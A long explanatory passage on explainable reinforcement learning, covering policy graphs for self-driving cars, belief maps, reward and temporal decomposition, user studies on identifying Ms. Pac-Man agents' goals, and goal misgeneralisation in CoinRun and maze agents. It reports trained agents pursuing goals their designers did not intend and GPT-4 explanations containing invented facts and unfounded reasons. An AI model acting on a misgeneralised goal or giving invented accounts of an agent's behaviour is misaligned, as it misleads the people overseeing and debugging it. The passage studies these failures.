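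The stop-sign desire has a similar flaw. By its definition, a car that has stopped properly and is pulling away counts as ignoring the sign if the sign is still in front of it. This may be why ignoring stop signs came up more often than slowing down for them.

The totals in the table are also evidence against reading these patterns as aims. Adding the unsafe desires to the safe ones raised coverage by only 0.3 percentage points, from 75.4% to 75.7%. So about 95% of the time that the car had an unsafe intention, it also had a safe one. The safe intention was probably often to keep to its lane, which a car does by driving straight on. A driver who only wants to stay in lane and a driver who wants to ignore pedestrians would both drive on, so driving on has a weight of evidence close to zero.

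Comparing states that differ only in whether a pedestrian is present would be more informative. If the car braked just as often without pedestrians as with them, their presence evidently didn't affect its braking. But that might be because the car failed to detect them.

### One braking car, two sets of questions

In one nuScenes scene, the recorded car is changing lanes when another vehicle cuts in from the far left without signalling. The recorded car brakes. According to the graph, it braked to further a lane change to the left, with a 20% probability of an expected increase of 0.008 in the intention value. However, the graph favoured accelerating to the right instead.

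Montese and colleagues suggest that the car was avoiding a collision, which was not among the listed desires. Adding that desire would help only if the features also changed, because the state records whether a relevant object is ahead but not whether that object is cutting in.

With the car's planner and a simulator, someone could easily test why the car braked. They could remove the other vehicle to see whether the car still braked, then make the car drive on to see whether it crashed. The recordings don't allow either test. They also can't show what the car predicted the other driver would do, or which of two results of braking affected its decision.

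CEMA can explain an action by a purpose only if that purpose is a component of the reward function. The components listed for IGP2 include no term for obeying signs, because rules such as giving way are built into its manoeuvres. If a car with this kind of reward function regularly rolled through stop signs, CEMA might explain each case by the time saved, without reference to the sign. A policy graph can include a desire about stop signs whether or not the designers thought of one, and it can show how often the car rolls through them across hundreds of drives.

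A regulator could also build a policy graph without the manufacturer's cooperation, use it to find suspicious patterns, and then ask for simulations of those cases. Tracing patterns back to the recordings can reveal errors in the data as well. In the scene with the braking car, the intention to change lanes appeared later than the manoeuvre, and the researchers found that part of a lane divider was missing from the map.

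## Splitting an agent's value estimates by outcome

CEMA finds the purpose of a lane change by rerunning a simulation of the traffic and comparing travel times and collisions. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may have no planner to rerun. But many such agents calculate a Q-value for each action and take the action with the highest one, so the Q-values are an obvious place to look for the outcome an agent expects from an action.

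The difficulty is that a Q-value is an average. Suppose one action earns a reward of 5 for certain, and another earns 10 or nothing with equal probability:

Q(sure reward) = 1 × 5 = 5

Q(gamble) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Someone who sees only the 5 cannot tell which of these the agent is about to do. Discounting makes this worse. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a Q-value of 9 could mean a certain reward of 10 one step later or a 90% chance of 10 right away.

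### What a Q-value leaves out

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that nobody can recover an agent's expected outcomes from its Q-values after training. Their proof uses a path that forks twice, where the agent goes up or down at each fork. Repeating the first move at the second fork earns 2, and switching earns 1. The best routes are therefore up-up and down-down, and the starting point has a value of 2 whichever one the agent takes, so that value doesn't show which route it will choose. For the same reason, it is unsafe to predict an agent's route from what other agents with similar Q-values did.

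The theorem covers only problems with more than one best policy, but the ambiguity can also arise when there is only one. An agent whose only available action has a value of 5 could still be facing either the sure reward or the gamble.

The proof does not fully support the paper's claim that no method can produce such explanations after training. Someone with the full table of Q-values and a map of the forks could work out that an agent that has gone up will go up again, because that action has the higher value. But they could not recover the experience behind each Q-value. This matters most when a Q-value is wrong, because rerunning the agent then shows what really happens after the action, which may differ from the outcome the agent's estimate reflects.

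### Keeping a record of expected visits

Yau and colleagues solve this by having the agent learn a second table during training, which they call a belief map. For an action a in state s, the map H(s, a) lists every combination of state and action and gives the number of times the agent can expect to reach it, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it updates the map in the same way:

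Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [1(s, a) + γ × H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value there. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate, and γ is the discount for one step of delay. The term 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The first rule adds up rewards, while the second adds up visits to each state and action.

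A belief map is consistent with the Q-values if multiplying the expected visits by their rewards gives the Q-value back:

Q(s, a) = Σ (expected visits to x, b) × (reward for x, b)

The sum runs over all states x and actions b. The sure reward and the gamble have equal Q-values but different maps. The map for the sure reward contains one visit to an outcome worth 5, while the map for the gamble contains half a visit to an outcome worth 10 and half a visit to one worth nothing.

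Yau and colleagues prove that the two tables stay consistent throughout training if both start at zero and each state and action has a fixed reward. The tables are consistent at the start, and every update mixes old and new estimates in the same proportions, so they remain consistent. The proof doesn't apply to neural networks, which start from random values. The researchers warn that an explanation could then misstate the agent's intention.

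Their blackjack experiment shows why the agent's own estimates matter. They trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of recorded plays, then compared the two agents' maps for taking a card when holding 7 against a dealer's 5. The poorly trained agent's map gave more weight to going bust, which explains why it stops drawing cards too early. Replaying the game would show only the true odds of going bust, whereas the agent stopped because of its own estimates.

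In a second experiment, an agent balanced a pole on a moving cart. The simulation always produced the same movements when rerun from the same position, yet the belief map was spread over many states. The researchers think this is because the agent received only a rough description of the cart's position and speed, so it could not distinguish situations that would turn out differently.

The third agent drove a taxi that had to collect a passenger and take them to a destination. Early in a trip, its map showed several possible routes on top of each other, and these narrowed to the shortest one as the taxi got closer. In one state, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different but equally good routes, so the ambiguity from the proof also occurred in a trained agent. In another state, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

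Belief maps become very large. The taxi problem has 500 states and 6 actions, so the agent needs 3,000 Q-values, but a full set of maps contains 9 million numbers. A map also shows only averages, so half a visit each to a bank and a bakery could mean that the agent goes to one or the other each time, or that it goes to both half the time and neither the other half. Yau and colleagues did not test whether the maps help people understand an agent.

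### Splitting the reward by type

Explanations can be much smaller if the reward is a sum of parts that people already understand. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues train an agent to estimate a separate Q-value for each part. These values add up to the ordinary Q-value, and the agent still chooses the action with the highest total.

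Suppose a spacecraft that is trying to land can fire an engine to go right or left, and its estimates are:

| Action | Fuel | Crash | Landing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −2 | −1 | +9 | 6 |
| Left | −1 | −4 | +8 | 3 |
| Right minus left | −1 | +3 | +1 | 3 |

The last row gives the action contribution of going right, with going left as the baseline. If a crash subtracts 20 points, a safe landing adds 10 and rewards are not discounted, then going right cuts the chance of a crash from 20% to 5% and raises the chance of a safe landing from 80% to 90%. It also uses more fuel.

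With three parts, a user can read the whole row. But the reward in the strategy game Dota 2, for example, has more than ten parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons needed to justify the choice. It has two halves:

- The first half is the smallest set of advantages that adds up to more than all the disadvantages together. Going right has one disadvantage, worth 1. Avoiding a crash is worth 3, so it is enough by itself. The better chance of landing would only equal the disadvantage, so it would not be enough.
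- The second half shows why the explanation needs every advantage in the first half. It is the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than the chosen advantages with the smallest one left out. Leaving out the crash advantage gives 0, so the extra fuel, worth 1, is enough.

The explanation is that the spacecraft went right to avoid a crash, even though this used more fuel. If the fuel penalty had been 3.5 larger for going right than for going left, avoiding a crash would not have outweighed it, and the explanation would also have included the landing.

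We can check this answer by removing one part of the reward at a time. Right still scores higher than left without the landing values (−3 to −5) or without the fuel values (8 to 4). Without the crash values, both actions score 7, so only the risk of a crash explains the preference for right.

The explanation depends on how somebody divided the reward, though. If the designers had counted fuel and crashes together as "costs", going right would be better on costs by 2 and better on landing by 1. It would then have no disadvantages, and the explanation would never mention that the spacecraft used extra fuel to reduce the risk of a crash. (The paper says that both halves are empty in such a case, although by its formula the first half would still contain one advantage.)

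The separate estimates also have to describe the same future behaviour. In an earlier method, the estimate for each outcome is calculated as if the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that outcome. Juozapaitis and colleagues show how this goes wrong in a grid containing gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs. Standing directly below the treasure, the agent walked into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the estimate for gold was calculated as if the agent could still collect the gold first. The estimate for treasure was calculated as if the agent would take the treasure later, but it collected neither.

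Their own method avoids this by calculating every part as if the agent will take the action with the highest total value. They prove that the separate values converge to the correct ones when the agent stores them in a table. A neural network version also came very close to the correct values in the grid.

Juozapaitis and colleagues also applied the method to Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a crash loses 100 points and a safe landing earns 100. To guide learning, designers usually add shaping rewards for progress, such as slowing down or getting closer to the landing pad. In one example near the pad, the agent preferred firing its main engine to doing nothing. The minimal sufficient explanation included speed and distance to the pad, while the crash penalty hardly mattered. They found the same pattern at most other points and concluded that the agent's choices depended almost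 entirely on the shaping rewards.

This is useful for an engineer to know, but it doesn't show that avoiding a crash was unimportant to the agent. The Q-value of doing nothing covers a pause of only one step. The agent can fire the engine a moment later, so the pause rarely causes a crash. The crash estimates for the two actions will therefore be nearly equal, even for an agent trained only to avoid crashing. A better baseline would be an agent that leaves the engine off for several seconds.

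*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers baselines like this for an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. A user can ask what would have happened if a pump had stayed at one setting for a while, if the agent had been more cautious, or if a simple on-off rule had controlled the pumps. For "more cautious", the system moves each pump only part of the way to the agent's chosen setting. For example, if a pump is at 4 volts and the agent chooses 8, the pump might go only to 6. The system then simulates the result and compares it with what the agent did.

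To split value estimates by outcome, someone must first divide the reward into parts. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* that existing methods either needed prior knowledge of the environment or made the agent perform worse. Kim and colleagues use a language model to rewrite the program that calculates the reward so that it returns each part separately. A second model checks the code and a third suggests corrections. Checking that the parts still add up to the original reward is easy, but it doesn't show that they are the most informative parts or that their names are accurate. Kim and colleagues' headline accuracy of 96.7% measures how often the system chose the right explanation tool for a user's question, not whether the explanations were correct.

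### Splitting the reward by time

Dividing the reward by type doesn't show when the agent will receive it. Towers, Du and colleagues, in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024), illustrate this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. The table shows how much each step adds to the Q-value, with a discount of 0.95 per step:

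| Direction | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting. The drone goes down because the coins come sooner, which the two Q-values alone would not reveal.

Temporal reward decomposition trains a neural network to output a row like this for each action, with one number for each of the next N steps and another for everything after that. The network learns each number from its own prediction at the following step, because a reward three steps away now will be two steps away then. The row adds up to the action's Q-value but can't be recovered from the Q-value alone.

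Towers and colleagues tested this on agents that other researchers had trained to play Atari games. They retrained the agents to predict the next 40 rewards, and the retrained agents scored about as well as the originals. However, the explanations describe the retrained agents, whose Q-values differed slightly from the originals'.

In Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward roughly every eight or nine steps. Each reward counted as 0 or 1 during training, so the expected reward at a step equals the probability of receiving one. The agent assigned high probabilities to rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead. It spread its prediction of the fourth reward over steps 30 to 40, so it expected to hit something around then but was unsure of the exact step. These probabilities don't identify which alien it would hit.

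The method can also compare two actions. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the predicted reward came slightly sooner for firing than for doing nothing, and after that the two predictions were the same. Towers and colleagues infer that an agent that didn't fire now would probably fire a moment later. The same effect can hide the risk of a crash in Lunar Lander, but in Seaquest the timeline makes it visible.

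The predictions can also show which parts of the screen matter for rewards at different times. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, the ball had the most influence on the reward predicted for the next step, while the remaining bricks had more influence on the reward predicted 40 steps ahead.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) splits predicted outcomes by both type and time. For each future step, the method estimates how much of each part of the reward the agent will receive or how likely a particular event is. For the spacecraft, it could give the probability of a crash two seconds from now and of a landing ten seconds from now. It learns these estimates from the agent's observed behavior, so it needs neither a simulator nor any change to the agent. It also covers actions that the agent would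 not normally choose. Ruggeri and colleagues report that the explanations were accurate in their experiments and helped them see how to adjust the reward.

The method makes new predictions about what will happen if the agent follows its policy. It doesn't try to recover expected outcomes from Q-values, so it doesn't contradict the claim that they cannot be recovered after training. Applied to the poorly trained blackjack player, it would learn the true chance of going bust. That would show that stopping early was a mistake, while the belief map shows what led the agent to make it.

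Timelines are hard to read for anyone who doesn't know how reinforcement learning works. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) uses a language model to summarise the timelines in ordinary language, and tests whether the summaries help people identify an agent's goal in Ms. Pac-Man.

### Turning values into chances of success

Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, avoid rewards altogether when they explain a robot's choice. They want a robot to be able to say that it went left because this gave it a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal, rather than because the Q-value was −0.181. They propose three ways to calculate the chance:

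- The robot remembers every attempt and counts how often each action was part of a successful one.
- It learns the probability of success alongside its Q-values, using a similar update rule that counts a success as 1 and everything else as 0.
- It converts the Q-value into a probability with a formula.

They compared the three in a simulated building where a robot had to get from the first of six rooms to the last without leaving through an exit on the way. Two symmetrical routes led to the goal. After 50 attempts, the memory method gave a 70% chance of success for going right and 48% for going left. In a second test, where the robot's movements were partly random, it gave 51% for right and 69% for left. The building was the same both times, so these figures mostly reflect which route the robot had explored more. After 300 attempts, the estimates for both routes were about equal, so they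 could no longer explain why the robot chose one over the other.

The conversion formula is the cheapest method because it needs no extra learning. Without random movements, it is:

chance of success = 1 + ½ × log₁₀(Q-value / reward for success)

The formula sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. Its estimates agreed closely with those of the memory method in the building, where the goal was only a few steps away. But a discounted Q-value falls with distance even when success is certain. With the discount of 0.9 that Cruz and colleagues use, the formula would give a robot that is certain to succeed a success probability of about 50% if the reward were 22 steps away, and zero if it were 44 steps away.

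They also used the formula for a robot arm that had to sort six objects. It gave a 59% chance of success for grabbing an object and 38% for moving left. The robot earned 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last, so it could collect rewards without finishing. The formula would give a chance of just over 50% to a robot that sorted one object as fast as possible and then stopped, even though that robot would never complete the task, so the 59% is not a reliable estimate of the chance of sorting all six.

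Cruz and colleagues tried the explanations on one person with a real robot, and they say they need larger studies. People probably find a percentage easier to understand than a Q-value, which makes it more important that the percentage is right.

### What an agent predicts and what it aims at

A belief map contains predicted outcomes, although Yau and colleagues call them "intended outcomes". Like the cooking agents' intention values, the map doesn't separate aims from side effects. Multiplying each outcome by its reward removes any side effect that has zero reward.

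An outcome that earns a reward should count as the purpose of choosing one action over another only if it affects which one the agent takes. Going right also raised the spacecraft's chance of landing safely, but the spacecraft would have gone right without that improvement, so a safe landing wasn't the purpose of the choice. A minimal sufficient explanation comes close to this standard, as long as the reward is divided into sensible parts and the baseline is a real alternative.

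Success probabilities and belief maps give attainment probabilities or something close to them, and differences between separate Q-values give action contributions. None of these methods calculates goal probability, because they take the goal from the reward function or from whoever defined success. If the agent learned to pursue something other than what its designers intended, the designers' names for the parts of the reward could hide this.

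What the split shows also depends on whether the value estimates control the agent's actions. The Atari agents choose whichever action has the highest Q-value, so splitting that value shows part of the calculation behind the choice. Other agents, including the one that controls the water tanks, choose actions with a separate network and use the value estimates only to help train it. Their estimates show what an action is likely to lead to, but the agents don't use them when they act.

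Agents that produce their own subgoals offer more direct evidence. Cruz and colleagues mention an approach in which an agent learns to break a task into steps that people can understand. Suppose a robot has to build a tower and outputs "get the red block" before moving. A user can read the subgoal much as a programmer can look up the goal of the coffee-fetching agent. However, the robot has learned to produce these words, and they may not control its movements. To test this, someone could change the subgoal to "get the blue block". If the robot still fetches the red one, the subgoal was not guiding it.

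## Whether people can name the goal in Ms. Pac-Man

Splitting an agent's value estimates can show which outcomes affect its choices, but readers may still not be able to tell what the agent is trying to do. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). They trained four agents on different rewards in Ms. Pac-Man, then gave 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent had.

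### Four agents and four kinds of explanation

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase her, and she loses a life if one catches her. Four energy pills each turn the ghosts blue for a while, and then she can eat them too. The agents received these rewards:

| Goal | Reward | When it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 per dot | Every 2 to 3 steps |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 per pill or ghost | Every 20 to 30 steps |
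| Survive | +0.5 per step alive | Every step |
| Lose a life | −0.5 per step alive | Every step |

The first three are sensible ways to play. The researchers added the fourth to see whether explanations also reveal a goal that no human player would have.

They picked 20 situations from the game and explained what each of the four agents would do in each one. There were four kinds of explanation:

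- A video showed what the agent had done in a similar situation in the past.
- A chart showed the reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, based on temporal reward decomposition, with a short summary by GPT-4o.
- A sentence described the agent's next action.
- A saliency map highlighted the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action.

Each participant answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation. For each one, they chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. The table shows the number of correct answers for each goal, out of about 100, so guessing would give about 25 correct.

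| Explanation | Dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 | 34.9% |
| Next action | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 22.5% |

With the videos, 44 participants got at least three of their four answers right. The number was 9 with expected rewards, 8 with the next action and 5 with saliency maps. About 5 would have done so by guessing.

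The videos probably did best because they show behaviour, from which participants could infer a goal much as people did when they watched aliens move through a maze. But nobody in the study watched ordinary footage of the agents playing, so we can't tell whether finding a similar past situation helped more than ordinary footage would have.

### Which goals people confused

People who watched videos of the dot-eating agent chose "pills and ghosts" 46 times and the right answer 41 times. Towers and colleagues attribute this to overlapping strategies. Participants also mistook the agent whose goal was to lose a life for the pills-and-ghosts agent 28 times, perhaps because both head towards ghosts and differ mainly in whether the ghosts are blue. Participants chose "pills and ghosts" for 153 of the 400 videos, which partly explains why they recognised the pills-and-ghosts agent so often. Only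 45% of those answers were right.

Participants could identify the agent whose goal was to lose a life because only that agent had negative expected rewards. They recognised it 51 times and rarely chose "lose a life" for the other agents. They could not tell apart the three goals with positive rewards. When they chose one of these for an agent that had one, they were right 32% of the time, about the same as picking one of the three at random.

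The negative sign also results from how the researchers wrote the reward. When later rewards count for less, a penalty of 0.5 at every step until death ranks strategies in the same order as a single positive reward for dying. An agent trained on the positive reward would have the same best strategy, but its chart would contain no negative numbers.

Participants could have used the timing of the rewards to tell the other three goals apart, since the agent whose goal was to survive expected a reward at every step. But they mistook this agent for the dot-eating one 42 times. Towers, whose thesis covers the same study in more detail, suggests that most people don't know enough about reinforcement learning to connect the timing of rewards to a goal.

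The summaries may also have been part of the problem. In an example from another game in the thesis, the expected reward peaks at 0.27, which in that game means a 27% chance of breaking a brick. In its summary, GPT-4o wrote that the agent would probably break a brick "with a high level of confidence", although the prompt had explained how to read the numbers as probabilities.

A single action is often too little evidence to identify a goal. In 9 of the 20 situations, agents with different goals had the same best action, and in five of those the agents were the dot-eater and the survivor. The 46 correct "survive" answers overstate how well participants recognized that goal, because they gave that answer 144 times and were right only 32% of the time. In terms of Bayes' rule, participants relied more on their prior than on the evidence. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe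 an agent is trying to stay alive.

When people saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues conclude that the maps consistently misled people, who expected the neural network to use different parts of the screen for a goal than it did. But if people had only been guessing, the most common answer would still have been wrong for all four goals about a third of the time. The clearest sign of a real misunderstanding is the agent whose goal was to lose a life. People mistook it for the dot-eater in 37 answers and identified it correctly in only 16.

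### Feeling sure and being right

After each set of four questions, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well that kind of explanation helped them understand the agent's goal. The table compares these ratings with accuracy and shows how often people were confident or very confident in an answer.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Share of answers given with confidence | Accuracy of those answers | Rated understanding |
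|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People rated the next action just below the videos and rated the expected rewards lowest. But those who read the next action did barely better than guessing, and they were right only 21% of the time when they were very confident.

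Confidence predicted accuracy better for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. So people had some sense of when a video gave them enough information, but they didn't recognize how little they could learn from a sentence about the next move.

People who spent longer on the questions did somewhat better overall (correlation 0.33). Accuracy didn't improve over the 16 questions, which is unsurprising because nobody told participants whether they were right. The survey had no attention checks after the introduction, and several participants wrote that the task or the explanations confused them. Some wrong answers were therefore due to the survey rather than the explanations.

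### What a known reward makes it possible to test

Unlike the ratings of the automated car's explanations, every answer in the Ms. Pac-Man study could be marked right or wrong, because the researchers knew which reward they had used to train each agent.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue for tests of this kind in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Ratings of satisfaction or understanding record opinions and can change with the wording of the question or the people who answer it. Someone fixing a faulty agent needs an explanation that helps them do it.

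The paper compares three things people could try to predict: an agent's next action, its overall goal, and its subgoals. The next action is easy to check, but people may guess it, and one action out of hundreds reveals little about a long plan. The overall goal reveals more, but researchers have to train a separate agent for each candidate goal. A subgoal, such as crossing the nearest bridge, would often be the most useful thing to know when something goes wrong. But researchers have no agreed definition of a subgoal and no objective way to identify an agent's true one, so they might have to label subgoals by hand.

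Each test also limits what an explanation can contain, because one that named the goal would score 100% on goal prediction whether or not it helped with anything else. The saliency maps' low score shows that they are a poor tool for this task. But they were never meant to reveal a goal, and they may still accurately show what influenced the next action.

An agent can learn to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. Towers and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes made moves that served their goals poorly, and they suggest training the agents for longer. If an agent had learned a different goal, a participant who recognised that goal would have lost a point.

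Real debugging is also harder than this test, because the participants chose from four goals, one of which was always correct, and an engineer with a misbehaving agent has no such list. All the questions came from one game, and 97 of 100 participants had played it before. Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies of agents with known rewards, by teams led by Huber and Septon, also found that people did poorly but felt confident.

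### Language models that describe another agent

People could have a language model describe what the agent is doing instead of interpreting charts and maps themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) converted 50 episodes of an agent's play into text and had GPT-4 Turbo summarise the agent's behaviour. Of 192 participants who watched an agent play a game where it had to find a key and unlock a door, 75.5% preferred the written summary to a video of highlights.

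The participants then had to match a summary to one of three short clips of different agents. Both groups did better than guessing, but those who read text did no better than those who watched highlights for any of the three agents. As before, participants preferred text even though it brought no measurable gain in accuracy.

Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. But the model had only a description of the task and a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reason it gave was an inference. Six graduate students checked the summaries against two-minute videos. They agreed with 82% of the points, with partial matches counted as half. All six rejected a claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls", which attributes a habit of attention to it.

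Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, scored the reasons themselves. Their agents search a 20-room building, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. The agents used three strategies: dealing with rubble and victims as soon as they turn up, exploring every room first, or walking a fixed route and ignoring everything. The later version, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), explains that the strategies were hand-written rules. The true goals were therefore known, as they are for the coffee-fetching agent.

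The method trains a decision tree to copy the agent. A decision tree reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a room contains rubble. GPT-4 then writes an explanation from the questions and answers that led to the action. For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote some explanations from samples of the agent's past states and actions, and others with no information about the agent's behaviour beyond the current situation and action.

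An expert then checked each explanation for the agent's strategy and its exact goal, such as the room it was heading for. GPT-4 also had to predict the next action and give a reason, which the researchers call the intent. In the table, the rows for the first two strategies cover situations where both strategies would lead to the same current action.

| Agent's strategy | Information about behaviour | Strategy right | Goal right | Next action right | Intent right |
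|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue at once | Decision tree | 90% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| | Past actions | 60% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| | None | 70% | 75% | 80% | 75% |
| Explore first | Decision tree | 90% | 35% | 90% | 95% |
| | Past actions | 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| | None | 0% | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| Fixed route | Decision tree | 80% | – | 40% | 25% |
| | Past actions | 5% | – | 65% | 0% |
| | None | 0% | – | 35% | 0% |

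Without the decision tree, GPT-4 assumed that the agent wanted to rescue people. It was fairly accurate when this was true, even with no information about the agent's behaviour, and nearly always wrong when it wasn't. People showed the same weakness in the Ms. Pac-Man study, where they tended to answer "survive". Testing only sensible agents would not have revealed this weakness.

The fixed route shows why researchers should score actions and intents separately. GPT-4 detected from past actions that the agent moved north and south, and it predicted 65% of the agent's next moves, but it never identified the reason for the movement.

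Between 0% and 15% of the explanations based on the decision tree also contained invented facts or faulty reasoning, as did between 12% and 60% of those written with no information about behaviour, depending on the strategy and situation. Basing explanations on past actions did not reliably reduce these errors. In a preference study by Zhang and colleagues, about half of the explanations based on past actions contained invented facts. The 40 participants liked these explanations no less than the accurate ones.

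In the 2025 version, 29 participants predicted an agent's next move more accurately after reading explanations based on the decision tree than after reading explanations based on past actions or getting no explanation. In another test, on a version of Pac-Man, GPT-4o ranked explanations against the facts. Among the explanations GPT-4 wrote, those written without information about the agent's behaviour ranked first for correctness in 40% of cases, compared with 32% for those based on the decision tree. A model can apparently produce a correct-sounding explanation of a move from general information about how people usually play Pac-Man, without any information about the player.

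The data are too sparse to support Zhang and colleagues' firm conclusion that people cannot reliably detect inventions. They base it on the finding that the explanations participants flagged were not significantly more likely to contain one. But by the reported margin of error, the odds of flagging an explanation could have been anywhere from a quarter as high to ten times as high when it contained an invention.

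More worryingly, some participants in the interviews recognised that an explanation did not match the agent's strategy, but liked it as much as the accurate one, or more, because it could have been true of a different agent.

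## When several goals fit the same behaviour

An agent like those in the Ms. Pac-Man study can reliably collect its training reward while pursuing a different goal, as long as both goals require the same actions during training. Putting the agent in a situation where the goals require different actions can show which one it is pursuing.

### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent's character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, the coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the character collects it, dies or runs out of time. An agent whose goal is to get the coin will therefore play the same way as one whose goal is to reach the end of the level.

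In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 game levels with a coin at the end of each, then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent still played competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The agent's behaviour during its 200 million training steps could not have revealed the problem, because each move was equally likely whether the goal was to reach the coin or the end of the level.

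The agent's success rate is a poor guide to its goal. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. It often ran into the coin along its path without seeking it out.

A success rate of 59% can even be strong evidence against the goal. Suppose an agent that wants the coin would get it in 95% of levels, and an agent that ignores it would get it in 55%. The weights of evidence for "ignores the coin" over "wants the coin" are then:

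Each missed coin: ln(0.45 / 0.05) = 2.20

Each collected coin: ln(0.55 / 0.95) = −0.55

Over 100 levels with 59 coins collected, the total is about 58 in favour of "ignores the coin". The agent is fairly likely to get the coin, but the probability that it is aiming for the coin is close to zero.

The success rate also makes it harder to apply the term "goal misgeneralisation". Langosco and colleagues' definition requires the agent to be pursuing a goal and to earn a low reward in the new situation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define the first condition formally but not the second, so it is unclear whether collecting 59% of the coins would count as a low reward.

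### Candidates that the coin test missed

More than one goal still fit the agent's behaviour after the coin was moved. In training, the coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable.

| Situation | If it wants the coin | If it wants to touch the wall | If it wants to keep moving right | What the agent did |
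|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Went to the end |
| Coin elsewhere | Goes to the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Usually went to the end |
| Permeable wall | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall or returns to it | Goes through the wall | Went through it all 114 times it got there |

The agent had a separate network, called a critic, that estimated the value of each situation during training. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent ran straight through the wall, so anyone who inferred its goal from these estimates would have wrongly concluded that it wanted to reach the wall.

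In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so whether this is a mistake depends on which one its designers intended.

A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, including those it had no use for. Sometimes it even tried to collect the pictures of keys that showed what it was already carrying.

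### Making the goals come apart in training

Designers can also separate the goals before the agent learns the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent pursued the coin much more reliably if just 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere. Separating the goals was harder in mazes, where an agent trained to reach a piece of cheese near the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

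*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why a few unusual levels may not be enough. Ordinary training maximises the average reward. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in 1,000, and an agent that ignores it still gets it half the time in those levels. Ignoring the coin lowers the average reward by only 0.05%, so training may never correct this behaviour. The paper proposes minimising the agent's largest expected regret instead, where regret is the difference between the reward it gets and the most it could have got. In the unusual levels, ignoring the coin gives an expected regret of half the available reward, however rare those levels are.

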